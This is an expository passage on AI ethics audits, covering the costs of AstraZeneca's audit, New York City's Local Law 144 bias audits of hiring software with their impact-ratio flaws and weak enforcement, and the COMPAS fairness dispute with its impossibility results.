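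Mökander and Floridi cite a European Commission estimate that certifying one AI system under the proposed EU AI Act would cost €16,800 to €23,000 on average, or about 10 to 14% of its development cost. Critics considered the estimate too low. By comparison, AstraZeneca's staff time alone would cost €100,000 at an assumed €50 an hour, but its audit covered governance across the company as well as several projects.

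Mökander and Floridi argue that companies nevertheless have clear incentives to pay for such audits. They cite an estimate that a software bug can cost up to 15 times more to fix in the testing phase than in the design phase. But AstraZeneca's auditors were not looking for bugs, so the audit could have saved money this way only if better procedures led developers to find faults earlier. The study did not measure whether they did.

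### Later evidence

AstraZeneca's audit left its effects unmeasured, as is typical of AI ethics audits. *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing* (2024), a study based on interviews with 34 people in seven countries, found that these audits follow the stages of a financial audit but tend to lack robust measures of success, external reporting and the involvement of the people affected.

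Auditors may now be asking for stronger evidence. The accounting firm PwC (2026) tells companies that auditors will want proof that a control has operated, such as sign-offs, issue logs and records of bias tests, not just a written policy. Records of bias tests at least contain information about how the system behaves, although the audited company produces them. To show that an audit improved a system, somebody would still have to test the system before and after the audit, as Raji and Buolamwini did with face analysis software, and preferably compare it with similar unaudited systems.

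AstraZeneca still leaves most decisions about AI to its business areas. Brian Dummann, its chief data officer, said in CDO Magazine's *Should AI Governance Stand on Its Own?* (2025) that no central group decides which projects go ahead. The office that oversees the company's data is now responsible for AI governance, and the newest part of that governance is the process for managing AI risk. He said the company was "still evolving how we manage risk and approvals", and gave no figures on whether its AI systems had become fairer or safer since the audit.

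## New York City's compulsory bias audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to commission a yearly bias audit of certain hiring software and to publish a summary of the results. It was the first law in the world to compel bias audits of commercial software. The City Council passed it in 2021, and the city has enforced it since 5 July 2023.

In New York, the auditor must calculate how men, women and different racial groups fared, and the employer must publish the figures. AstraZeneca's auditors, by contrast, tested no software and reported in private. But New York's auditors do not have to ask why the employer chose the software, who supervises it or whether it finds good employees.

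### Which tools the law covers

The law applies to "automated employment decision tools", programs that use machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to help decide whom to hire or promote. It covers only jobs tied to an office in the city, including remote jobs. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law covers early screening as well as the final decision, but not software that only looks for potential applicants.

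The tool must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, which the city's rules define narrowly. A tool meets the definition only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other evidence, such as a recruiter's opinion. For example, a company that gives a CV-scoring program's score half the weight in its decisions and an interview a third needs an audit, but a company that buys the same program and reverses those weights does not.

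Each employer decides whether its tool meets the definition, and job seekers have no formal way to challenge the decision. For *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) read the 46 public comments on the final draft of the rules. Civil society groups often asked the city to drop the words "substantially assist", because employers could use them to declare themselves exempt. Businesses, many of which thought the law too broad and burdensome, wanted to keep the words, and the city did. Some of the researchers belonged to groups that had submitted comments, so they were not neutral.

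### What employers must do

An employer that uses a tool covered by the law must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must not work for the employer or the vendor, have a financial interest in either, or have helped develop the tool. The city does not license or approve auditors. The employer then publishes the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group and the results. It must also tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. It does not have to offer them a human assessment instead, unless another law requires one, for example because of a disability.

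These duties fall on employers, not the vendors that build the tools, although job seekers have sued one vendor directly in *Mobley v. Workday*. An employer that breaks the law risks a fine of $500 to $1,500 a day for each violation. The law does not specify whether a violation means one tool, one job advertisement or one applicant, so it is unclear how large the total fine could be.

Local Law 144 does not require employers to fix or stop using a tool, even when the audit figures they publish suggest severe discrimination. Other laws still prohibit discrimination, but the department that enforces Local Law 144 does not enforce them, and it refers discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

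Local Law 144 specifies what the auditor must measure but sets no passing score, so a tool cannot fail the audit. An employer can violate the law only by skipping the audit, not publishing the results, or not giving the required notices.

### How the impact ratio works

The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If 100 men and 100 women apply for a job and the software advances 50 of the men and 45 of the women, the women's impact ratio is 45% / 50% = 0.9, and the men's is 1. The auditor repeats the calculation for seven racial and ethnic groups and for each combination of sex and race, so a full audit contains 23 ratios.

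American employers usually compare such ratios with the four-fifths rule, under which a ratio below 0.8 suggests adverse impact, meaning that a practice puts one group at a disadvantage, whether or not anybody intended it. The rule comes from federal guidelines, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal laws against job discrimination, has called it "merely a rule of thumb". Employers may be able to justify their methods even if the ratio is below 0.8, and may still have discriminated if it is higher. The ratio also doesn't account for who was qualified for the job, and it can conflict with other definitions of fairness.

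The women's 0.9 would therefore look reassuring. But applicants often decline to state their sex or race, and the auditor leaves those people out of the calculation. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, worked out how far the missing people could change a result. Their formula assumes that every applicant of unknown sex belongs to the group in question. The lowest possible rate then follows if the software rejected all of them, and the highest if it advanced all of them:

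lowest rate = *s* / (*n* + *x*)

highest rate = (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*)

Here *n* is the number of known applicants in the group, *s* is the number of them the software selected, and *x* is the number of applicants whose group is unknown. Dividing each rate by the rate of the most selected group gives the bounds on the impact ratio. The table adds 20 applicants of unknown sex to the example and keeps the men's rate at 50%.

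| Assumption about the 20 applicants | Women's selection rate | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the official calculation | 45 / 100 = 45.0% | 0.90 |
| All women, all rejected | 45 / 120 = 37.5% | 0.75 |
| All women, all selected | 65 / 120 = 54.2% | 1.08 |
| Half women, all of these rejected | 45 / 110 = 40.9% | 0.82 |
| Half women, all of these selected | 55 / 110 = 50.0% | 1.00 |

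With only 20 of 220 people missing, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.75 to about 1.08, on either side of the four-fifths line. A ratio of 1.08 would mean that women did better than men, and the city's definition would then give women a ratio of 1 and men a ratio of about 0.92.

Gerchick and colleagues accept that the applicants whose sex or race is unknown are unlikely to all belong to one group. If half of them are women, like half of the known applicants, the women's ratio stays above 0.8 even in the worst case. An auditor could often narrow the range further, because an employer that does not know an applicant's sex still knows whether the software advanced that person. The law requires the auditor to report how many applicants are of unknown sex or race, but not how many of them the software advanced.

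Many tools give each applicant a score instead of choosing who goes forward. The rules for these tools replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants. Employers, however, set their own cut-offs. Suppose 52 of 100 men and 48 of 100 women score above the median, which gives women a ratio of 0.92. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 14 of them are men, the women's ratio for interviews is 6 / 14, or 0.43, but the employer would have to publish only the first ratio.

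### What 116 audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports from 31 organisations, containing 116 audits that each covered one tool and one type of job. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no public register and employers put the reports in different parts of their websites. Some employers replaced the previous year's report with the new one at the same web address, which erased the old figures. The lead researcher works for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against discrimination, but the team published its data and code so that others can check the results.

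In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, and none from comparisons by sex alone. This doesn't show that half of the tools discriminate, because with up to 23 ratios in each audit, one may fall below 0.8 by chance, especially in a small group. In a group of ten, one extra rejection lowers the selection rate by ten percentage points. Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, which removes some noise but also means many audits give no ratio for Native Americans or Pacific Islanders.

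The audits might have shown worse results if they had included the missing data. In 83% of them, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several, applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest. When Gerchick and colleagues applied their formula, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the share fell to 28%. Many audits therefore establish little, and these percentages do not measure how many tools are biased.

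Some audits contained no information about real applicants. The rules allow an auditor to use "test data" if the employer has too few records for a statistically significant result, and 16% of the reports were based on such data. The city has not set requirements for test data or defined statistical significance. In at least one audit, the auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores favour no group except by chance, so an audit that uses them would find little bias in any tool. Another audit used test data that gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

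Most auditors used records of real applicants, often pooled from several employers. An employer may rely on a pooled audit if it contributed some of its own data or is using the tool for the first time. An employer that supplied 200 of 20,000 applicant records could treat women very poorly without visibly changing the result. Readers could seldom tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. The reports that JetBlue, Pfizer, Citizens and Burlington posted on tools from HireVue, a vendor of interview software, seemed to share some results. Pooling may explain this, but Gerchick and colleagues could not confirm it.

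Auditors did not even calculate the prescribed impact ratio in the same way. The rules require them to divide each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, so no ratio should exceed 1, yet 54% of the audits contained one that did. Auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison, for instance when a very small group had the highest rate. Missing dates were a plainer breach of the rules. Employers must publish when they began using the tool, but Gerchick and colleagues could not find that date for 86% of the audits.

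Most of the problems, however, did not involve breaking the law. An employer could comply by publishing a pooled audit that omitted results for applicants of unknown race and relied on a median score the employer never used as a cut-off. Such an audit would reveal very little about how the employer treats its applicants.

Audits at the crime laboratories that Jin and colleagues studied could also satisfy the standard without testing the software as people use it. An analyst has to estimate how many people's DNA is in a sample before the software can assess it, and that estimate affects the result. Two of the four laboratories tested the software with the correct number, which analysts do not have in real cases. In tests by New York City's laboratory, analysts underestimated the number for 25 of 40 samples that contained five people's DNA. Unlike the loosely worded DNA standard, Local Law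 144 prescribes an exact formula, but it allows so much freedom over the data that the formula gives little protection.

A weak legal standard makes audit washing easier, because an employer can truthfully say that an independent auditor has examined its software as the law requires. When the law took effect, NBC News ran a headline saying that companies would have to prove their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist". One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were free of any bias, although the public version omitted the number of applicants in each group. An audit based entirely on test data came with a dashboard that showed every result in green. Another auditor announced that tools had "passed", even when it did not know the race or sex of most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

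### Employers that published nothing

Most employers appear to have published no audit. About five months after enforcement began, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would, and found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13 (Wright and colleagues, *Null Compliance*, 2024). Gerchick and colleagues later found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

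These low numbers do not prove that the other employers broke the law. An employer without an audit may not use such software, or may have decided that its software does not "substantially assist" anybody. It may also be waiting for an auditor or hiding an unfavourable report. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", because an outsider can count the employers that comply but not those that do not. A regulator that reads only websites cannot count the non-compliant employers either.

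Employers also have financial reasons not to publish audit results. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for a single violation at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and a published ratio below 0.8 could help someone bring one. An employer that expects a bad result may therefore prefer to risk a fine.

This may have made the published results look better than those of hiring software in general. Of the 386 impact ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% were above 0.8. The later finding that half of all audits had at least one ratio below 0.8 is consistent with this, because each audit contains many ratios. But if employers with poor results were less likely to publish, neither figure is representative of the tools that New York's job seekers encounter.

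### How the auditors saw it

Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts between July and December 2023, the law's first six months in force. Most of the auditors approved of the law's aims but did not think it worked well. Their main practical difficulty was getting data, and one auditor called the vendor "our only adversarial" party. The law makes the employer responsible for the audit, but the vendor often holds the records, and some vendors refused to share them or cited confidentiality agreements.

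Auditors also had more freedom than they thought safe. One said that an auditor acting in bad faith "could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The city prohibits auditors from guessing applicants' sex or race, but interviewees said this still happened, often based on names. One client had no data on gender and assumed that half its applicants were women, because about half of Americans are. Other clients argued that their software could not be biased because they had never collected such data.

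The interviewees disagreed about what independence required. Several had worked for their clients before, and some sold both audits and advice on fixing any problems the audits found. American law restricts such combinations in financial auditing. Two interviewees worried about the financial incentive, while another said that working closely with clients improved the clients' data and therefore the audit. Both views are plausible, but an auditor who depends on a client for further work has a reason to be lenient. A few early audits were not independent at all, because employers had another of their own departments do them.

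### The state's audit of the city

The city department relied mainly on complaints to find violations. This was unlikely to work, since an applicant who never received a notice would have no reason to suspect that a tool was involved. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints when *Null Compliance* appeared, and in 2025 Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called enforcement by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings, which cover July 2023 to June 2025. The department found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about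 hiring software to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department.

The department had an "Enforcement Workbook" for its reviews but did not use it, and it did not consult the city's own technology office. The state's audit was more demanding than the reviews it criticised, because the Comptroller could compare the department's work with a written procedure and repeat it on the same material. The department agreed to most of the recommendations. It promised to train staff, direct complaints to the right people, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, ask employers to demonstrate their tools. The demonstrations matter most, because reviewers cannot tell from a website how much weight an employer gives to a score.

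The department has since gained a more aggressive leader, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission and became commissioner in early 2026. The mayor, Zohran Mamdani, has expanded the department's budget and staff. In October Levine set out an AI strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. A month later, in a warning to clients titled *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale advised companies to list any automated hiring tools they use. There is no clear sign yet that the department has fined anyone under Local Law 144 or changed its rules on bias audits.

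New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic and automated employment tools affect employees. Illinois regulates employers' use of AI more directly. Since January 2026, as Cunningham and Witt (2026) explain, its human rights law has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice when they use it. An employer can therefore break the Illinois law if its software discriminates against applicants, but can comply with New York's Local Law 144 whatever its audit finds.

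### The case for the law

The best argument for Local Law 144 is that it produced data nobody outside the companies had before. The EEOC would usually need to pursue a discrimination complaint to obtain such figures. Researchers can now download the results of 116 audits and compare tools, auditors and racial groups. They know about the random scores, the missing applicants and the low ratios only because the law made employers publish audit results. Wright and colleagues, who criticise the law heavily, also credit it with making more information available about some of the tools.

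Some auditors thought that the law had also changed their clients' behaviour. One said that clients had been "frugal" with their data but gave full access once early results indicated a problem. Another described clients who moved from denial through despair to acceptance. Several used the audit as a chance to urge companies to govern AI more carefully. These are second-hand impressions from people who sell audits and advice, but they are plausible, since a manager who sees a low ratio for the first time may well want to know why. One interviewee compared the law to a first pancake, which is "always pretty awful", and suggested that it would help improve later efforts.

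Better rules could fix many of the faults. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a public register of audits, results for applicants of unknown race or sex, and measurements at the cut-offs that employers actually use. They also recommend requiring employers to register an audit before using a tool. A pass mark would be harder to design. Because each audit has 23 ratios and some groups are very small, a strict minimum of 0.8 would fail some fair tools by chance. It would also give employers another reason to declare their tools exempt, unless the city limited their freedom to do so.

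No one yet knows whether the law has reduced discrimination. Raji and Buolamwini tested new versions of face analysis software on the same portraits, so they could show that it had improved. In New York, Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of the successors seemed to reuse data from the same period, and the researchers could not establish from any of the comparisons whether the vendor had changed the tool. Job seekers also gained little they could act on. An applicant who finds a worrying ratio cannot compare it with the record of the employer's human recruiters, because no law requires employers to publish that record.

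Changes in federal policy could affect the norm that the city borrowed. Local Law 144 takes its race and sex categories from the EEO-1, a form on which large employers report the make-up of their workforce. In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) proposed abolishing the form. If it does, the city may have to write its own categories into the law. According to The National Law Review, the commission also plans to rescind its interpretation of the federal guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule, with final action projected for November 2026. Employers would then have even less guidance on which ratios are too low, though auditors could still calculate them.

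## The COMPAS dispute and what an audit can say when norms conflict

In 2016 an American news organisation and a software company examined the same court records and disagreed about whether the company's software, COMPAS, was biased against Black defendants. COMPAS predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The two sides largely agreed on the figures but judged them by different norms, and researchers soon proved that no such tool can satisfy both norms except in unusual circumstances. Better data and stricter enforcement would improve New York's audits of hiring software but would not have settled this dispute.

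### Two verdicts from the same records

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is software made by Northpointe, now part of Equivant. It combines a defendant's answers to a questionnaire with official records to produce a risk score from 1 to 10. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Race is not an input. In Broward County, Florida, judges used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

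In May 2016, ProPublica's *Machine Bias* accused the software of bias against Black people. A companion article, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, explains the method. Through a public records request, the reporters obtained the scores of all 18,610 people the county scored in 2013 and 2014. They kept those scored before trial and searched public records for new arrests over the following two years. They counted a new arrest as reoffending unless it was for a minor matter such as a traffic ticket. The reporters treated both medium and high scores as a warning, or flag, because, according to Northpointe's guide, both interested supervising agencies.

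COMPAS had flagged 45% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend (805 of 1,795) and 23% of the white defendants who did not reoffend (349 of 1,488). These percentages are the false positive rates. The opposite mistake was more common for white defendants. COMPAS had rated 48% of the white reoffenders as low risk, compared with 28% of the Black reoffenders.

Northpointe answered with a 37-page paper, and Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* says the company "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias. Northpointe's norm was predictive value, the share of flagged people who go on to reoffend. By ProPublica's own count, 63% of the flagged Black defendants reoffended and 59% of the flagged white ones. A judge could therefore read a flag in much the same way whatever the defendant's race. Northpointe called the unequal false positive rates "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring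 rules" on groups whose scores differ. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp (2016), in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, also rejected the charge of bias and attributed it to faulty statistics.

ProPublica stood by its findings and argued that Northpointe had considered only how the tool looked to its customers, the judges. Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, told the reporters that the system might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective, but "from the perspective of a criminal defendant it could be biased".

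ProPublica confused the two rates in this reply. It wrote that COMPAS had misclassified 45% of the "higher risk" Black defendants and 23% of comparable white ones. Those are the percentages of non-reoffenders whom the software flagged. Among the defendants it flagged, 37% of Black defendants and 41% of white ones did not reoffend, so white defendants fared slightly worse on that measure.

Some of the technical objections were easier to resolve. Northpointe argued that counting medium scores as flags inflated the false positive rates. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* reported that the disparity grew when only high scores counted, with Black defendants who did not reoffend three times as likely as white ones to be flagged. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later reported that an inconsistent cut-off date had raised the overall reoffending rate in the data from 36.2%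 to 45.1%. This mistake distorts the predictive values but has little effect on the false positive rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

### Why both sides can be right

Imagine two groups of 1,000 defendants. In group A 50% reoffend, and in group B 20% do. Statisticians call this share the base rate. A tool flags 500 people in group A and 200 in group B, with these results:

| | Group A | Group B |
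|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Flagged, and reoffend | 300 | 120 |
| Flagged, but do not reoffend | 200 | 80 |
| Share of flagged people who reoffend (predictive value) | 60% | 60% |
| Share of reoffenders whom the tool flags | 60% | 60% |
| Share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags (false positive rate) | 40% | 10% |

In both groups, 40% of flags are mistaken, and the tool catches the same share of reoffenders. Yet a person who will not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. The tool flags more people in group A, so it makes more mistaken flags there, and these fall on only 500 non-reoffenders, compared with 800 in group B.

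Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, expressed the relationship in a formula:

false positive rate = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *v*) / *v*] × *c*

Here *p* is the base rate, *v* is the predictive value and *c* is the share of reoffenders whom the tool flags. The formula gives a false positive rate of 1 × 0.667 × 0.6 = 0.4 for group A and 0.25 × 0.667 × 0.6 = 0.1 for group B. If *v* and *c* are the same for two groups but *p* differs, the false positive rates must differ. In the Broward County data, the base rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Given similar predictive values, COMPAS was bound to have unequal false positive or false negative rates, whichever score counted as a flag.

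A designer can choose which inequality to accept, but each choice has drawbacks. To lower group A's false positive rate to 10% while keeping the predictive value at 60%, the tool could flag only 125 people in that group. Of these, 75 would be reoffenders, and the tool would miss the other 425 reoffenders. Chouldechova calculated that a similar change to COMPAS would mean missing about 70% of Black reoffenders. Alternatively, the designer could equalise both kinds of error and let the predictive values differ. One crude way is to make the tool less accurate for group B until it flags 320 of the 800 non-reoffenders. Only 27% of flagged people in group B would then reoffend, and 240 more people would be wrongly flagged without any benefit to group A.

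Chouldechova thinks unequal predictive values may be the best choice in some cases, because even a small difference in them leaves much more room to balance the errors. One way to do this is to set a different cut-off for each race. Two defendants with the same score could then be treated differently because of their race, which many people would call discrimination.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for tools that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. They considered three conditions:

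- **Calibration within groups.** Among people to whom the tool assigns a 60% risk, 60% reoffend, and the same holds for every other score, in each group separately.
- **Balance for the negative class.** People who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- **Balance for the positive class.** People who do reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

A tool can meet all three conditions only if the available information allows perfect prediction or the two groups have equal base rates. It can come close to meeting all three only if one of these exceptions nearly holds. The theorem applies to any risk estimates, including a judge's intuitive ones. Kleinberg and colleagues did not recommend any of the conditions over the others.

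Which inequality matters more depends partly on what happens to the people the tool flags. Suppose a flag adds 12 months in jail. People in group A who would not have reoffended then serve an average of 4.8 extra months, and those in group B serve 1.2. But some courts and probation services use risk scores to decide who receives help. If a flag leads to a place on a training course, a high false positive rate means more people get a course they did not strictly need, and few of them would call this unjust. An auditor who tests only the software would report the same rates in both cases.

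### From agreement to acceptability

Suppose an auditor's tests support the claim that a tool meets some norm N. A court deciding whether to use the tool wants to know whether it is acceptable. The court can conclude that it is only by also assuming that N is the right norm for the purpose, and further testing against N cannot establish that assumption. A larger sample would make Northpointe's predictive values more precise, but it would not give anyone a reason to prioritize them over false positive rates.

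A failed audit, too, shows bias only if the system ought to meet the norm being tested. *Machine Bias* called COMPAS biased because its false positive rates were unequal, which assumes that such rates should be equal. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* argues that calling an algorithm biased, at least in policy and advocacy, makes a moral demand on other people, such as that they correct it or compensate its victims. On this view, accusers owe the public a justification for their norm as much as the accused do.

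The premise is hard to establish because fairness is what philosophers call an essentially contested concept, one whose meaning people dispute for serious reasons. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) apply this idea to COMPAS and read the dispute as a disagreement about values. Predictive parity, meaning equal predictive values, reflects the view that a score should mean the same thing for everyone, while equal error rates reflect the view that no group should suffer more from the tool's mistakes. Jacobs and Wallach say that debating this in mathematical terms hides the choice from the people it affects most.

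Broad ethical principles also hide the disagreement. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, counted at least 84 initiatives that had published principles for AI, and warned against mistaking their similar wording for agreement. Both Northpointe and ProPublica could have signed a statement that risk scores must be fair, and an auditor could not have used AstraZeneca's commitment to fairness to decide which of them was right. Mittelstadt objected that developers then interpret such words "as they see fit". *Technology as uncharted territory* (2024) dates the peak in the publication of AI principles to around 2018 and reports that many AI ethicists now think focusing on them was insufficient at best.

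An auditee that interprets the words can choose a norm it already meets, a practice known as "ethics shopping". Northpointe had an obvious interest in preferring predictive value, though it had respectable arguments for doing so. An auditee can also choose which groups to compare. Among people COMPAS rated high risk in Broward County, 61.2% of the men and 47.5% of the women reoffended within two years. Judged by a version of Northpointe's own norm, the tool did acceptably by race but poorly by sex. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, which the county did not use.

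The argument has limits. Accountants also check a company's books against rules they have not proved right, but few investors worry about this, because they broadly accept the rules and the company did not write them. If one tool does better than another on every measure that anybody takes seriously, a reader can prefer it without choosing a norm. People can also change their minds about a norm after seeing an auditor's results. Somebody who favoured predictive parity might reconsider on learning that it allows one group's false positive rate to be four times another's. Still, in cases like COMPAS, where the norms conflict and the auditee may choose among them, a pass on its own gives a sceptic little reason to accept the system. Defenders of auditing can reply that somebody other than the auditee should choose the norm, or that there are ways to make the auditee's choice trustworthy.

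### Letting the law decide

A legislature has the authority to choose which measure of fairness an audit must use, and auditors and software companies do not. New York's Local Law 144 prescribes the impact ratio, so an employer cannot substitute a measure that makes its software look better. People who dislike the impact ratio can still accept that the city was entitled to choose it, and can campaign to change the law.

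But legal norms often don't specify what counts as fair. Local Law 144 sets no passing score, and a general ban on discrimination does not say whether courts should equalise false positive rates or predictive values. A norm that is precise in one field may also not suit another. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (Binns, 2017) draws on the idea of "spheres of justice", that different parts of life have different rules of fair distribution. Most people accept tests for jobs, for example, but not for the right to vote. Binns suggests that equal opportunity may be enough in hiring or insurance, while airport security may need equal outcomes, so that no group is searched more than others even if the groups differ in risk.

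New York's measure would work badly in criminal justice. Men reoffend more often than women, so if a court required equal proportions of each to be flagged as likely to reoffend, some women would stay in prison longer than more dangerous men. Chouldechova likewise considers equal selection rates suitable for employment but hard to defend for predictions of reoffending.

The law also determines which groups an auditor compares. Binns warns that a fixed list of legally protected groups can discourage people from asking why the law protects those groups. COMPAS uses information about crime among a defendant's family and friends and in the neighbourhood. Luck egalitarians, who think that nobody should be worse off because of circumstances they did not choose, would object to this even if it affected every race equally. An auditor who compares only races and sexes would miss the problem.

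When the law is specific, an auditor can establish whether a system is lawful, which companies and courts need to know. This does not establish whether the law sets the right norm. The law also cannot supply the norm for an ethics-based audit, which goes beyond legal duties.

### Letting the public decide

Public deliberation could supply a norm where the law does not provide one, and could include the people the system affects. Amsterdam, for instance, consulted residents while developing a model to detect welfare fraud. A group of defendants, victims of crime, judges and other citizens could discuss how many people it is acceptable to detain by mistake to prevent one more offence. They could do so without formulas, which would partly address Jacobs and Wallach's complaint that mathematics shuts out the people with most at stake.

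One philosophical version of this idea is public reason, which John Rawls did much to develop. It requires people who exercise power over others to justify their rules by principles that all reasonable citizens can share. For example, a court could defend a risk score by appealing to equality or public safety, but not to a religious doctrine. In the COMPAS dispute, however, both sides appealed to equality. Shared principles can rule out some bad justifications, but they may be too general to resolve a disagreement between two good ones.

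A demand for public justification can also support different sides of a dispute. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* uses it to argue against imposing egalitarian accounts of bias on people who may reasonably reject them. Other critics worry instead that a society's shared values may be prejudiced, and that agreement would then only make the prejudice look respectable.

Somebody must also decide who takes part in the deliberation. If the participants vote, people who will never receive a score may outvote members of the group that suffers most of the mistakes. Jacobs and Wallach criticise a well-known proposal for fairness between individuals because it relies on a measure of similarity "as agreed upon by society", a phrase that leaves out how hard it would be to reach such agreement.

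Deliberation can produce a decision that its opponents have reason to respect. Someone who argued for equal false positive rates and lost may still think the chosen norm is wrong, yet accept that the court did not impose it arbitrarily. This matters a good deal in a democracy, but an auditor's finding that the tool meets the norm is still not evidence that the norm is right.

### Disclosing and justifying the choice

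A less ambitious reply is that the auditee may choose its norm, provided it says what it chose and why. Jacobs and Wallach ask people who measure fairness to state what they mean by it, so that others can see when two measurements concern different things. Mittelstadt also asks for a justification of each step from a principle to a practical requirement, because agreement on the principle does not justify the later steps. For example, a company might go from "risk scores should be fair" to "no race should suffer more mistakes", and then to "false positive rates may differ by at most five percentage points". Almost everyone accepts the first statement, Northpointe would reject the second, and the company would have to justify the five-point limit in the third separately.

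Political philosophy can help with such justifications. *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (2021) matches statistical measures of fairness with philosophical doctrines of equal opportunity to show which measure suits which context. An auditee that used such a guide would at least have to defend its view of the context, although people who disagree about equal opportunity will probably also disagree about which measure suits that context.

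Some parts of a justification can be checked against evidence. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish disputes over values from disputes over whether a measurement captures what it is supposed to capture. COMPAS predicts reoffending, but the records contain only arrests. As Chouldechova notes, US police solved about 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes in 2015, so many offenders never appear in the data. If the police are also more likely to arrest Black people than white people for the same conduct, the records exaggerate the difference in base rates. The false positive rates that one side cites and the predictive values that the other cites would then both be unreliable. An auditor could investigate whether the records are distorted in this way without first deciding what fairness means.

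Disclosing the norm makes ethics shopping visible but does not prevent it. Northpointe stated its norm openly and defended it at length, and a company that preferred any other common measure could also find serious arguments for its choice. Announcing the norm before the test would be a stronger safeguard, because the company could not then run several tests and publish the best result. But a company that knows its product well can often guess which norm the product will meet.

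### Capabilities instead of ratios

Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, think principles and fairness ratios are both poor foundations for an ethics-based audit. Principles are so vague that a company and its auditor may understand "autonomy" differently, and it is unclear what in software would show that it respects autonomy. Ratios are precise, but there are many, and some are incompatible. Developers can pick "the most convenient" one and skip the ethical reflection that the audit was supposed to prompt.

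They take their norms instead from the capability approach, which the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed to judge how well people's lives are going. A capability is something a person is really able to do or be. Someone who is fasting and someone who is starving both go without food, but only the person fasting could choose to eat. Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities, including bodily health and control over one's environment, and argues that human dignity requires a minimum of each.

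In the capability approach, conversion factors are the personal, social and environmental conditions that determine whether a technology expands anyone's capabilities. A bicycle greatly expands what a person can do in the Netherlands, which has cycle paths, but not in a desert. An auditor would therefore ask which conditions the developers took for granted. In Ratti and Graves's procedure, developers first write a detailed account of how they built the tool. Software then finds the passages about conversion factors, and internal auditors with a background in ethics or social science examine them.

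Their main example is an American algorithm that selected patients for extra medical care. It used past health care spending as a measure of need. The algorithm predicted spending equally well for Black and white patients, so it looked fair by that standard. But people with poor access to doctors spend less than equally ill people with better access, so the algorithm rated Black patients as healthier than white patients who were just as sick. A capability auditor would have asked early on whether all patients could get care when they needed it. Similarly, developers of a tool that selects diabetic patients for deliveries of healthy meals should ask whether the patients have a freezer and a microwave.

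These questions can expose a faulty assumption before anyone calculates a ratio, but they are less helpful when two people's interests conflict. Ratti and Graves report that Nussbaum allows no trade-offs among the central capabilities, and they admit that the minimum level of each is unclear. A judge deciding whether to release a defendant has to weigh the defendant's freedom against the safety of possible victims, and a rule against trade-offs gives the judge no guidance. Using the questions also requires accepting Nussbaum's list of capabilities, which is a norm like any other. Ratti and Graves describe their procedure as a proof of concept for medicine and do not report a trial of it. An auditee that adopted it would have fewer convenient ratios to choose from but much more freedom to interpret the answers.

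### Reporting results under several norms

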